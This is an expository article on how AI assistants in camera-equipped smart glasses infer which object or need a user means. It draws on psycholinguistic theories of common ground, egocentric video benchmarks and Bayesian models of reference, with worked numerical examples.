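# How AI assistants that share a user's view infer what the user means

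## What does it mean for an assistant to share its user's view?

A situated assistant is an AI assistant that senses its user's surroundings during a conversation, through a camera and microphone that the user wears or holds. Smart glasses are the most familiar form, but a headset or a phone with its camera running also works. The camera supplies egocentric video, which is video from the user's viewpoint, usually recorded by a head-worn camera. A vision-language model, which takes images or video along with text, then generates a text reply. This setup is appealing because users can speak as they would to a companion at their side.

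People leave a great deal out when they speak to a companion. Someone with a nut allergy who asks "is this one all right?" while holding a cereal bar in a supermarket is asking about the ingredients. On a railway platform, the user probably wants to know whether the train there stops where they want to get off. Someone holding a screw beside a half-built bookcase is asking whether it is the right length, and someone wearing a jacket in front of a shop mirror wants an opinion on it. A model that has only the words cannot tell which of these the user means. An image of the scene rules out most of them, but it may not be enough, since a picture of a cereal bar does not show that the person holding it has an allergy.

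### Four kinds of request that depend on the scene

What the words leave out varies from one request to the next, and so does the information that would fill the gap.

The question "How much is that?" doesn't specify the referent of "that", which is the thing the speaker means by the word. "That" is a deictic expression, a word such as "this" or "there" whose meaning depends on the situation in which someone says it. Once the assistant has identified the right object, it only has to find a price. In a sample request from Meta's *How to use live AI on AI glasses*, a help page for the company's smart glasses, the user asks which plants would go well in "that corner", which is also unclear because most rooms have several corners. Users often show what they mean through their actions. Schenck (2026), who tried Google's new glasses at a demonstration, reports in *Google's Intelligent Eyewear is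 great at translation* that picking up a product, or pointing at it, lets Gemini (Google's AI model) infer which text to translate.

When a user holding a scarf asks "is this a good gift?", the referent may be clear because nothing else in view competes with it. But the request leaves out the constraints: who the gift is for, what the occasion is, and how much the user wants to spend. A price tag or a birthday card in the basket would help, and the user's calendar might, but some of this information may exist only in the user's head. By contrast, one of Meta's sample requests for its assistant asks for gift ideas for two children, aged 6 and 8, who like arts and crafts. People include such details when they type into a search box, but they don't need to when they're in a shop with a friend who knows the children.

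The right answer to "What do I do next?" depends on the state of the activity. *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of assistants for step-by-step tasks such as cooking and furniture assembly, points out that a step that looks plausible in isolation can still be a mistake because of when the user performs it. Advice can be mistimed in the same way, so the assistant needs both the recipe or manual and a record of which steps the user has already done. The present scene may not show those steps, since a pan of soup, for example, looks the same with or without dissolved salt.

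The remaining kind is a need that implies an object without naming it. A cook who says "my hands are covered in dough" may want the tap, a towel, or someone else to turn the page of the recipe. In another example from Meta's live AI page, the user asks whether the assistant can see a substitute for butter. The user doesn't mention the bottle of olive oil on the counter, so the assistant has to work out what butter does in the dish and look for something in view that could do the same. This differs from "how much is that?", where the word "that" already refers to an object.

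Real requests mix these. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) describes a hypothetical traveller abroad who asks "will I get a ticket if I park here?", and the assistant answers by translating the parking sign. An assistant could translate the sign correctly and still give the wrong answer. "Here" is ambiguous if the sign applies to only one side of the post, and the answer may also depend on the time, the length of the stay and whether the driver has a permit.

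### Grounding and object localisation

Computer-vision papers often use "visual grounding" to mean finding the region of an image that an expression describes. "Object localisation" is a clearer name for that task, because researchers who study conversation use "grounding" to mean the exchange of evidence by which partners establish that they have understood each other.

An exchange at a market stall shows the difference between object localisation and grounding. The user faces a melon and a squash and asks "how much is that?", meaning the squash. The model selects the region of the image that contains the melon. Selecting the region is object localisation, and here the model got it wrong. If the assistant replies "four euros", the user gets the wrong price and has no reason to doubt it. If it replies "the melon is four euros", the user has evidence of how the assistant understood "that",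 and can answer "no, the squash". This second exchange is grounding. It can repair a failure of object localisation, and it is useful even when the model picked the right region, because the user cannot otherwise tell that it did. Grounding builds common ground, which is what both partners know or perceive, and take each other to know or perceive.

### What the device delivers

Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *From Seeing to Acting*, a survey of smart glasses, describe the input to such a system as a bundle of six streams:

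o = {I, A, U, P, G, D}

I stands for first-person images and A for speech and background sound. U covers motion and location, from inertial sensors and GPS among other sources. P covers spatial and interaction cues: gaze, hands, objects and body pose. G is for explicit interactions with the device, and D for the state of the device, including its permissions and privacy policies. Every stream except D reaches back over a window of recent time. The whole system is then a function:

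(y, s′, α) = F(o, s, q; B)

The outputs are feedback to the user (y), an updated memory and context (s′) and, optionally, an action such as setting a reminder (α). The inputs are the observations o, the existing memory and context s, and the user's intent q, which Zhang and colleagues define as "explicit or inferred". B is the budget set by weight, battery, heat and network. For a request like "is this one all right?", something has to compute q from the words, the other streams and the memory before F can return anything useful, and the formula leaves out this step.

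The streams also contain less information than the notation suggests. The word "video", for instance, implies more than the images provide. According to Meta's *How to use autocapture on AI glasses*, autocapture, which picks moments to photograph, takes a continuous series of low-resolution images. The page compares this to live AI, the mode in which users converse about what is in front of them. If the images were a few seconds apart, a cook could add salt between two of them and neither would show it. Low resolution also loses detail, most obviously in small print, such as the ingredient list where a cereal bar's nuts tend to appear.

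Power is one reason for this economy. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes designs in which a very low-power chip monitors motion and listens for the wake word, the phrase that activates the assistant, while the main processor stays dormant. Glasses cannot yet run the largest models, so the heavier reasoning happens on remote servers, which adds some delay and requires a connection.

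Fewer devices record gaze and depth than images and sound. Meta's Project Aria research glasses record eye movements in sync with their other sensors, but consumer products have fewer sensors. *I tested Google's $395 Intelligent Eyewear smart glasses* (Brown, 2026) lists a single 12-megapixel camera, several microphones, speakers, a button, a power switch and a touch surface, but no eye tracker. Without one, the assistant can at best tell which way the user's head is facing, and that can cover an entire shelf. Only three of the twelve products that Yuan and colleagues compare have confirmed spatial awareness. The assistant usually has to find the user's hands in the camera image, so it misses a hand outside the frame. The more expensive Meta Ray-Ban Display comes with a wristband that reads muscle activity, but Meta presents it as a way to operate the glasses, not to show which object the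 user means.

App data fills some of the gaps that sensors leave. Brown reports that Gemini can act on "text my wife" because the paired phone stores who that is. Contacts, calendars and past conversations are the most likely places to find a missing constraint, such as who the gift is for. But no stream in the bundle records whether the milk smells off or what the user had in mind when they picked up the carton.

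### What is on sale in late 2026

For working out what a user means, the important difference between the smart glasses on the market is when the camera runs. Meta (2026) says that its Muse Spark model now powers the assistant on its glasses in the United States and Canada. Users can ask about what is in front of them one question at a time, after the words "Hey Meta", or start a live AI session, during which the camera and microphone stay on until the user stops it. Google makes its glasses, Intelligent Eyewear, with Samsung, Warby Parker and Gentle Monster. They have no display, and Gemini uses their camera only when the user tells it to. Meta has a wider range than Google. Gangwar (2026), in *Meta's newest smart glasses are its most affordable ones yet*, reports a third generation of Ray-Ban Meta glasses from $449, glasses under Meta's own brand from $249, and new models with no camera.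 The Ray-Ban Display, which has a screen, launched in September 2025 at $799. Mehta (2026), in *You can finally pre-order Samsung’s smart glasses with Android XR*, gives a starting price of $395 for Google and Samsung's glasses, with pre-orders from November 12 and general sale from December 10, at first only in the United States and South Korea.

Brown learned that the last condition is meant literally. Brown held an object in front of the glasses and asked, "Hey Gemini, what is this thing?", and Gemini replied that it did not know what Brown was looking at. Google's staff explained that the request had to include an instruction to look. A person standing nearby would have understood from the word "this" and the object in Brown's hand that they were meant to look. The rule sensibly stops the assistant from collecting images with every question, but the user has to keep track of whether the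 assistant is sharing their view.

Capture on request also suits some kinds of request better than others. One well-timed image can be enough to answer "how much is that?", or to suggest a substitute for butter if the oil is in the frame. "What do I do next?" is harder, because the image shows the bookcase in its current state and may not show that the user put the back panel on the wrong way round ten minutes ago. A live session can in principle supply that history, for as long as the user keeps it running. Meta suggests sessions of 15 to 30 minutes for autocapture, which samples images in a similar way, but many recipes take longer.

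Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in July that Meta was testing a prototype that could raise greater privacy concerns than its current glasses. The Decoder's *Meta tests always-on AI glasses that capture your entire day*, relaying the Financial Times, describes a mode that records sound constantly and takes a photo every few seconds, so that the user can later ask about anything from the day. An assistant with that record would have far more information for interpreting requests that depend on earlier events. The glasses would also record everyone the user met, reportedly with no indicator light to warn them. The plans could still change.

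### How egocentric benchmarks began

An egocentric benchmark tests models on egocentric video. It consists of the footage, labels or questions that human annotators have attached to it, and a rule for scoring a model's output against the annotators' answers. Researchers needed such tests because footage from a head-worn camera is unlike most video. The picture swings with the wearer's head, the wearer's hands fill much of it, and the wearer, whose intentions matter most, is almost never in the shot. In November 2025, Li and colleagues wrote that models still learned mostly from third-person video and therefore did worse on first-person video.

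EPIC-Kitchens, released in 2018, contains videos of people cooking. Li and colleagues put it at 700 videos and about 90,000 labelled segments. A label typically pairs a verb with a noun, such as "open fridge". The basic task, action recognition, is to produce the pair from the segment. A harder variant, action anticipation, is to predict the pair before the action starts. Ego4D followed in 2022 with 3,670 hours of video of everyday activity from many parts of the world, and it added questions about the past. A typical question is "where did I put X?", where the annotator names X. The correct answer is the stretch of video that shows it.

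Later datasets came closer to assistance. In HoloAssist (2023, 166 hours), one person wearing a headset does a task while another watches the video feed and gives spoken guidance. Ego-Exo4D (2024, 1,286 hours) pairs first-person video of skilled activities with third-person video. In Zhang and colleagues' view, the central research question changed during this period from whether glasses can capture what the wearer experiences to whether a system can infer the wearer's progress and intent.

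Ambiguous requests were nevertheless missing from the early tests, and the way researchers made the tests probably explains most of this gap. The people in the EPIC-Kitchens and Ego4D footage had no assistant to talk to, so the recordings contained no requests to label. Annotators wrote the questions afterwards, while watching the video, and named the objects they had in mind. Ambiguous requests would also have been hard to score. A benchmark works best when each item has one right answer, but the right answer to "is this one all right?" depends on what the wearer wanted at that moment. The video does not record that, so two careful annotators could reasonably disagree.

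An easy remedy is to rewrite the question as "does the cereal bar in the user's left hand contain nuts?", which has one right answer that any annotator who can read the label can check. But the rewriting supplies the referent and the constraint, so the model only has to read the label. The rewriting also assumes that the user could have asked the question that way. Li and colleagues observe that people who need help with a procedure often lack the expertise to ask the right question, and that someone who has made a mistake without noticing it will not ask one at all.

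## How do people use a shared scene to understand each other?

Two people standing at the same shelf seldom have to rewrite their questions like this. When one asks "is this one all right?", the other usually knows which one they mean. Much of the theory of how people do this comes from the Stanford psychologist Herbert Clark and his co-authors, who treat conversation as something two people do together, like playing a duet. The theory began with a puzzle about how people can understand even ordinary remarks.

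### The regress of "I know that you know"

Clark and Marshall (1981), in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, ask what a speaker needs to know to be sure that a listener will think of the same thing she does. In their example, a cinema called the Roxy is holding a film festival, with a different Marx Brothers film every night. Ann asks Bob whether he has ever seen "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight", meaning *Monkey Business*.

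For Bob to understand which film Ann means, Ann must know more than what is showing. Suppose they both read the early edition of the newspaper, which wrongly listed *A Day at the Races*, and only Ann saw the correction in the late edition. Bob will think of the wrong film, so Ann must also know that Bob knows the right one. Now suppose Bob has seen the correction and circled it, and Ann has found the circle, but Bob doesn't know that she has looked at the late edition. He may assume that she still believes the old listing and pick *A Day at the Races* again. Ann therefore needs to know that Bob knows that she knows what is showing. In the next version, Ann marks the correction in pencil and watches, unseen, as Bob finds the mark. That meets the new condition, but Bob doesn't know that she saw him, so he may conclude that she expects him to think of the old film. Clark and Marshall add one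 more version, with a mirror, and point out that a similar counterexample can be built for any finite list of conditions.

Checking an endless list would take forever, yet people produce phrases like Ann's in a few seconds. Clark and Marshall doubt that people normally manage this by checking three or four levels and stopping, though they accept that it may happen in odd cases. Adults struggle at about the fourth level. In one study Clark and Marshall cite, fewer than a third of twelve-year-olds could handle the third level, although children of six to eight already seem to use "the" correctly much of the time.

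They answer that people look for a single event that settles every level at once. Suppose Ann and Bob sit at a table, looking at a candle between them, and each sees the other looking. Ann assumes that they are looking at the same time (simultaneity), that Bob is noticing the candle and not just facing it (attention), and that he would draw the same conclusions from the scene as she does (rationality). She can then infer that Bob knows about the candle, that he has inferred the same about her, and so on for any number of levels. Because she could infer any level this way, she doesn't need to work through them.

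The general rule, which Clark and Marshall adapt from the philosopher David Lewis, is that A and B mutually know some proposition p if and only if there is a state of affairs G that meets three conditions:

1. Both A and B have grounds for believing G.
2. G shows each of them that the other has such grounds too.
3. G shows both of them that p is true.

In the example, p is that there is a candle on the table, and G is the open presence of Ann, Bob and the candle. The newspaper stories don't meet the second condition. When Ann watches Bob in secret, they both know the right film, but Bob has no evidence of what Ann has just learned about him.

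Clark and Marshall call the candle scene physical copresence. "Perceptual copresence" is a more useful name when cameras and microphones are involved. It means that two partners perceive the same thing and each can tell that the other does. When the evidence is weaker, the speaker has to assume more. If the candle is in plain view but Bob hasn't noticed it, Ann can say "this candle" and rely on him to find it (locatability). If they looked at it earlier, she relies on his memory (recallability). If she has only mentioned a candle, she also relies on him having understood the mention. She can refer to its price even when no price tag is visible, because both of them know that candles cost money. "How much is that?" relies on both shared perception and shared knowledge, since the squash is in front of both partners and everyone knows that goods at a market have prices.

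This argument relies on invented cases. It explains what would justify Ann's confidence, but it doesn't establish that speakers and listeners reason this way from moment to moment. Psychologists have disagreed about that ever since.

### How partners settle on a name

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) recorded eight pairs of students seated at tables with an opaque screen between partners. Each student had the same 12 cards showing tangrams, abstract figures made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order, and the other, the matcher, had to put a shuffled set in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time, and overall the matchers misplaced only 2% of the figures.

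One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, but by the fourth round called it "the ice skater". Across all pairs, directors averaged 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, while their turns fell from 3.7 to about one.

The data suggest that agreement between the partners contributed to that, though practice alone might explain some of it. Within a round, the choice narrows as the matcher places each card, so later cards should need fewer words. This saving fell from 4.6 words per position in round one to 1.0 in round two and 0.4 in round six. It would have stayed the same if only the number of remaining cards mattered. Once a pair had a name for a figure, it hardly mattered how many other cards were left. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite earlier work by Krauss and Weinheimer, who found that people shorten their descriptions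 less when they speak into a tape recorder, where nobody can answer.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain the pattern as a cycle of presentation and acceptance. The director presents a phrase, and the matcher accepts it by saying "okay" or moving on. Otherwise, the matcher asks for more, adds a detail, or offers a different phrase. One director gave a long description of someone carrying something that stuck out to the left, with what looked like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked whether this was "the guy that's pointing to the left again", and the director agreed and used the matcher's phrase in the next round. The share of placements that took just a single phrase and an acceptance rose from 18% in round one to 84% in round six.

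On this account, people try to limit the total work that both partners do, which Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs call the principle of least collaborative effort. Unlike a theory of the efficient speaker, it predicts that people will knowingly use phrases that aren't good enough. A speaker who is short of time, or unsure what the partner will recognise, can say something rough and let the partner help to fix it. "Is this one all right?" is more sensible when the listener can easily ask "the one in your hand?" than when the listener will guess.

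Psychologists call this convergence on shared names entrainment, and the names are largely specific to the pair that made them. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) notes that wording varies much more between conversations than within one. *From partners to populations* (2021) describes experiments that replace the listener with a newcomer after six rounds. Speakers go back to longer descriptions, then shorten them again with the new partner. The final names are often meaningless to anyone who missed the start. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), the partners in 151 pairs described 20 tangrams separately, then played a matching game together with 10 other tangrams. The conventions they formed in the game carried over to figures they had never discussed together, which suggests that, as well as agreeing on names, they had come to see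 the figures in a similar way.

### How much understanding is enough

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines the grounding criterion as the point at which both partners believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. In an example from Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, someone who asks for an address so they can drive there sets a higher criterion than someone making small talk at a party. By the same reasoning, a shopper with a nut allergy who asks "is this one all right?" needs a higher criterion than a shopper who asks the same question when choosing between two colours of napkin.

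Partners look for positive evidence, not just a lack of complaints, that they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose. The most basic evidence is continued attention, which listeners often show with their eyes. Nods, murmurs and fitting replies are also evidence. To confirm which object is meant, people also point, look or touch. In an exchange that Clark and Brennan reprint, someone holding a photograph of a flower patch is asked the colour of "this flower". The person points at one, checks that it is the right one, and only then answers that it is off yellow. People confirm numbers by repeating them. Callers to British directory enquiries read the number back more than 70% of the time.

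However, a reply that fits the question can be weak evidence of understanding. At the market stall, "four euros" would have made sense whether the assistant had priced the melon or the squash.

What grounding costs depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight properties that a medium may have:

- copresence (the partners share a physical environment)
- visibility (they can see each other)
- audibility (they communicate by speech)
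- cotemporality (each message arrives roughly as its sender produces it)
- simultaneity (both can send at once)
- sequentiality (turns stay in order)
- reviewability (the receiver can go back over a message)
- revisability (the sender can edit it first)

Face-to-face conversation has the first six. A telephone call lacks copresence and visibility. A video call restores visibility but not copresence, since the callers see each other's faces but may not see what the other is looking at. When a medium lacks a property, some technique becomes difficult or impossible. Saying "okay" takes almost no effort in speech, where a listener can slip it in at the right moment, but in typed chat it may interrupt the other person.

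Camera glasses are roughly the reverse of a video call. The assistant receives an image of what is in front of the user, but the user can't see the assistant, which can't look puzzled or point at things. The user can easily show the assistant an object, such as a cereal bar, by holding it up. On glasses without a display, the assistant can give evidence of what it has understood only by speaking. Delays are also more disruptive in speech than in a letter or an email. Clark and Brennan observe that listeners read meaning into even short silences, and an assistant that sends images to a remote server will cause some.

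### Hearing everything is not enough

People understand a speaker better when they take part in the conversation than when they only overhear it, even if they have the same information. In *Understanding by addressees and overhearers* (1989), Schober and Clark had addressees do the matching task in conversation with a director, while overhearers tried to match the same cards from the same words but could not speak. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* reports that addressees were nearly perfect, whereas overhearers got about 80% right in the first round and about 90% by the fourth.

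Presentation and acceptance explain this result. A director keeps explaining until the addressee has understood and then stops, even if an overhearer needs one more detail. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) reports that partners build an understanding together, while overhearers only receive the result. Overhearers who joined in the third round did less well than those who heard the whole game. Still, 80% is far above chance, so even a silent listener can work out much of what is meant from the words and a view of the objects.

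A situated assistant can be an addressee or an overhearer. When the user speaks to it and it can reply, it has the addressee's advantage, if it makes use of it. When the user chats with a friend and later asks the assistant about "the one she liked", the assistant was an overhearer of that chat, and neither friend was checking whether it understood. An assistant whose camera and microphone start only on request may also have missed the start of the conversation.

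### What a view of the work adds

The screen in the tangram task hid each partner's cards and hands from the other. People talk differently without such a screen. Clark and Krych (2004) had directors tell builders how to assemble 10 Lego models. Some directors could see the builder's workspace, some could not, and some recorded their instructions on tape. Pairs were much slower when the director could not see the workspace, and builders who worked from tape made many more errors. When the director could see the workspace, builders used actions in place of questions, such as holding a block over a possible position or turning it round for the director to check, and directors changed their sentences midway in response.

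Darren Gergle, Robert Kraut and Susan Fussell extended this to computer screens, where they could control exactly what the partners shared. In their puzzle task, a helper knows the target arrangement of coloured blocks and a worker has to build it. The helper sees the worker's screen immediately, after a delay, or not at all. In *Action as Language in a Shared Visual Space* (2004), they found that workers with a shared view were less likely to confirm their moves aloud, since the helper could see them. In a 2006 study, they varied the delay and found that pairs tolerated up to roughly one second, after which their performance fell quickly.

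*Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks* (2013) reports experiments that separated two benefits a shared view usually brings together: knowing the state of the task and finding words that the partner will understand. When the two partners' perspectives were misaligned, the helper could still follow progress, but the view no longer helped the pair establish what they meant. For example, "to the left of the blue one" is little use if the partners disagree about which side is left. Shrinking the area that both could see instead reduced the helper's awareness of the task. A head-worn camera gives the assistant roughly the user's perspective, because it faces roughly the way the user faces. But the area it shows is limited by the frame and shifts whenever the user's head moves, so it helps with "what do I do next?" only while the work stays in the picture.

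### Do listeners really use common ground?

The theory implies that a listener should ignore things the speaker cannot see. Boaz Keysar and colleagues challenged this in 2000. In their experiment, a director and an addressee sat on opposite sides of a rack of open slots. Some slots had backs that hid their contents from the director. The addressee might see three candles of different sizes, with the smallest in a hidden slot. When the director asked for "the small candle", this could only mean the smaller of the two candles that both people could see. Eye-tracking showed that addressees often looked first at the hidden one, and sometimes reached for it. Keysar and colleagues concluded that listeners begin from their own view and use common ground afterwards to correct mistakes.

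Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003) objected that the hidden candle, as the smallest of the three, was the best match for "the small candle". Their own experiment used two identical shapes, one of which only the addressee knew about, so the description fitted both equally well. Addressees favoured the shared shape from the earliest measurable moment, although they still sometimes looked at the private one. Hanna and colleagues concluded that listeners use common ground immediately, but as one source of evidence among several, so a strong match between the words and a private object can outweigh it.

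The two results are compatible, but their interpretations differ on whether listeners initially process an utterance without using common ground, which is hard to test. In *Unconfounding Common Ground*, Keysar argues that many experiments fail to isolate the effect of common ground. A listener may pick an object that both partners have discussed because they share that knowledge, or only because the listener remembers the object well. A proper test has to keep the listener's information the same and vary only whether the partner has it too.

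In *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*, Barr, Sirniö and colleagues (2025) revisited phrases like "the small candle" in two eye-tracking experiments. "Small" usually lets a listener narrow the choice before hearing the noun, because it implies a contrast with something bigger. The researchers changed the display so that the phrase could become clear early from one partner's perspective and late from the other's. Conflict between the perspectives disrupted the inference, and the results did not fit existing theories of perspective-taking.

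People make egocentric errors even when they can see the back of the slot and know what it hides, though none of these findings suggests that they ignore common ground. The errors may do little harm in ordinary conversation, since a partner who sees a hand move towards the wrong candle can say "no, the other one".

### Does a camera create perceptual copresence?

We can test glasses against the conditions for the candle scene. If a user holds up a cereal bar and asks whether it is all right, the proposition p is that the bar is there. G would have to be a situation in which the user and the assistant both have the bar in view and each can tell that the other does.

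If the image is sharp enough, the assistant and the user both have good grounds for p. The difficulty is in what each can tell about the other. Ann can see from Bob's eyes that he is looking at the candle, but glasses have no equivalent cue. An indicator light or an active live session shows that the camera is running, but not whether the model recognized the bar, mistook it for a phone, or picked out the packet behind it. Brown's trial of Google's glasses failed more simply, because the user believed the scene was shared when the assistant had no image of it.

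The assistant also has incomplete evidence of what the user has noticed. The frame includes everything in front of the user's head, but the user may have noticed only a fraction of it. An unnoticed object is like the candle in the hidden slot, because the listener can see it but the speaker doesn't mean it. If an assistant takes "the small one" to mean the smallest item in the frame, and the user hasn't noticed that item, it makes the same error as Keysar's addressees. Gaze data would help, but most consumer glasses don't collect it, and a user can look straight at an object without noticing it.

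Simultaneity is trivial at a table but doubtful here. If the glasses capture an image every few seconds, or only once the request has ended, the bar in the image may not be the one the user was holding when they said "this". Locatability is also weaker than it is between people, because Bob can turn his head to find the candle, whereas the assistant has to ask the user to turn theirs. Recallability can fail because an assistant that captures on request has no record of the packet the user looked at a minute ago, or because one that records all day may retain things the user has forgotten or never saw. Rationality is harder to assume too. Ann can take for granted that another adult would draw the same conclusions from a candle on a table, but a user has much less basis for predicting what a vision-language model will conclude from an image.

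A camera alone therefore gives the assistant a private view of a scene that the user also sees, but does not create perceptual copresence. The assistant's position is similar to Ann's when she watched Bob read the newspaper without his knowing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes common ground as a property of sets of people, not individuals, so an assistant cannot acquire it by collecting more images.

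The gap often takes little effort to close. If the assistant replies "the oat bar in your left hand contains hazelnuts", the user learns what it saw and which object it took "this one" to mean, and can correct either. On glasses with a display, an outline around the bar could do the same without words. A user who knows that the camera is running can also help the assistant by holding the bar in the middle of the view or saying its name. How much of this an exchange needs depends on the grounding criterion. When a user asks the price of a squash, a wrong guess causes a moment's confusion. The shopper with the allergy needs to check that the assistant was looking at the right bar, and can't do so if it says only "yes, that's fine".

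## How can intent be computed from words and a scene?

To tell a user that the oat bar in their left hand contains hazelnuts, an assistant must first work out that they mean the oat bar. The user's words, their gaze and recent events can each indicate an object, but not always the same one. Probability theory offers a standard way to combine this evidence. Psychologists have used it to model human listeners, and engineers have built it into robots and other assistants.

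### A listener who uses Bayes' rule

Suppose that a listener has a list of objects that the speaker might mean. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each one:

P(referent | words, scene) ∝ P(words | referent, scene) × P(referent | scene)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(referent | scene), the prior, is the probability, before the speaker says anything, that they would refer to this object in this scene. P(words | referent, scene), the likelihood, is the probability that a speaker who meant this object would choose these words in this scene. The listener multiplies the two for each object, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 1. Each result is a posterior, the probability that the speaker means that object given the words and the scene.

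The likelihood requires a model of how speakers choose their words. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games*, proposed a simple one, which became the basis of the rational speech act model. They assume that speakers prefer words that rule out more of the alternatives:

P(w | r, C) = (1/|w|) ÷ Σ (1/|w′|), summed over every w′ in W

C is the context, the set of objects in front of both people. The speaker says the word w to mean the object r. |w| is the number of objects in C that w describes. W is the set of words that are true of r, and w′ stands for each of them in turn.

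*Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) illustrates this reasoning with three faces: one with a hat and glasses, one with only glasses, and one with neither. The speaker can mention either glasses or a hat, and says "my friend has glasses". "Glasses" describes two of the faces and "hat" describes one. By the formula, a speaker whose friend wears both would say "glasses" with probability ½ ÷ (½ + 1), or one third. A speaker whose friend wears only glasses can't truthfully say "hat", so would say "glasses" with probability 1. If the three faces were equally likely at the start, the listener assigns probability 0.75 to the face with only glasses and 0.25 to the face with both. Since "glasses" is true of both faces, the listener favors the one with only glasses only because a speaker whose friend wore both could have said "hat".

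The general version of the model replaces counting with a measure of how useful and how laborious each phrase is:

P(w | r) ∝ exp(α × [log L(r | w) − cost(w)])

L(r | w) is the probability that a literal listener, who knows only the prior and what the words mean, would assign to r after hearing w. The cost is the effort of saying w, and α measures how reliably the speaker picks the best option. With α at 1, no costs and equal priors, the formula reduces to the counting rule. Raising α to 4 increases the probability of the face with only glasses from 0.75 to about 0.94. The cost term matters for assistants that share a user's view because it explains why someone holding a cereal bar would say "this one" instead of reading out the brand name.

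Frank and Goodman tested the simple version on 745 people online, who looked at sets of three shapes and divided their bets among the possible answers. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given shape. A second group learned only that the speaker had used an unfamiliar word and bet on which shape the speaker meant, and these bets served as the prior. A third group made the same bet after seeing the actual word. The model's posterior correlated with the third group's average bets at r = 0.99, or at 0.87 without the cases in which it predicted 0 or 100.

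This is strong support, but only for a very restricted game. Speakers had only a couple of words to choose from, and Frank and Goodman had to measure the prior because they knew of no way to compute it. An assistant can't survey a few hundred people about every scene, so it must estimate the prior from the user's gaze, the user's hands and earlier conversation. Goodman and Frank also note that real speakers often include unnecessary details, and suggest that the model captures what listeners assume, perhaps optimistically, about speakers.

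### Ordering more milk

A user stands at a kitchen counter that holds one carton each of oat milk, cow's milk and juice, and says "order more of this milk". The numbers below are invented, but an assistant would do the same arithmetic with real ones.

| | Oat milk | Cow's milk | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior from gaze | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Fit of the words | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Product | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.002 |
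| Probability after the words | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
| Weight for the state of the carton | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| New product | 0.024 | 0.216 | 0.0002 |
| Final probability | 0.10 | 0.90 | under 0.001 |

The user has mostly been looking at the oat milk, so it has the highest prior. Gaze measurements are noisy, so the other cartons keep some prior probability. The words favour the cow's milk. "Milk" describes two of the cartons and "oat milk" describes one, so under Frank and Goodman's rule a speaker who meant the oat milk would say just "milk" a third of the time. If the household has no other everyday name for cow's milk, the same rule gives a probability of 1 that a speaker who meant that carton would say "milk". The table uses less extreme values, 0.4 and 0.8. The 0.02 allows for a slip of the tongue.

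The two milks tie, and re-examining the same evidence won't separate them. But the assistant also saw the user pour out the last of the cow's milk a few minutes ago. People tend to reorder what they have run out of, so an empty carton gets a weight of 0.9 and a full one 0.1. This raises the probability of cow's milk to about 0.90 and lowers that of oat milk to 0.10.

The weight depends on both the request and the carton. If the user had said "pour me some more of this milk", an empty carton would be evidence that they didn't mean the cow's milk. So the assistant has to know what people usually do with an empty carton, which it can't get from a camera.

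Now suppose the assistant mistook which carton the user emptied. The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 swap, and the same arithmetic gives 0.90 for the oat milk. The assistant is as confident as before, but about the wrong carton. The 0.90 measures how well the recorded evidence supports one answer over the others, and doesn't include the chance that the record is false.

An engineer can include that chance in the calculation. If there is a 0.8 probability that the emptied carton was the cow's milk and a 0.2 probability that it was the oat milk, the weight for cow's milk becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the weight for oat milk becomes 0.26. The final probability of cow's milk is about 0.74, which might be low enough that the assistant should ask before placing the order. This works only if the 0.8 is accurate, and a vision model that misidentifies a carton may also give the wrong answer a probability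 near 1.

The method makes two other assumptions. Multiplying the numbers treats gaze, words and the state of the carton as separate pieces of evidence about the referent. If the user is looking at a carton because they have just emptied it, the gaze and the emptying partly repeat each other, and the product overstates the evidence for that carton. The method also assumes that the list includes the carton the user means, because the probabilities add up to 1 over the listed cartons. If the user means an unlisted carton inside the fridge door, the method gives it a probability of zero.

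### When the user and the assistant have different views

The calculation so far uses a single scene, but an assistant's camera may cover things that the user hasn't noticed, like the candles that only the addressee could see. To explain how listeners handle such cases, Heller, Parisien and Stevenson, in *Perspective-taking behavior as the probabilistic weighing of multiple domains* (2016), proposed that listeners use both views at once and give each a weight. Ryskin, Stevenson and Heller (2020), in *Probabilistic weighting of perspectives in dyadic communication*, write this as a sum of two Bayesian listeners:

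P(r | w) ∝ (1 − ω) × P(w | r, speaker's view) × P(r | speaker's view) + ω × P(w | r, listener's view) × P(r | listener's view)

The symbol ω is the weight the listener gives to their own view, from 0 (only the speaker's view counts) to 1 (only the listener's view counts). When the listener can see everything the speaker can, the speaker's view is also the shared view.

Suppose a user has noticed two jars on a shelf, one medium and one large, and asks for "the small one". The assistant's camera also shows a third, smaller jar at the edge of the frame. For simplicity, assume that people always call the smallest jar they can see "the small one", and no other, and are equally likely to want any jar they can see. If ω is the weight the assistant gives to its own camera's view, the medium jar scores (1 − ω)/2 and the smallest scores ω/3. With ω at 0.27, the medium jar has an 80% probability of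 being the one the user means. With ω at 0.64, the smallest jar is more likely, at 54%. The answer changes at 0.6, and above that the assistant will fetch a jar the user didn't know was there.

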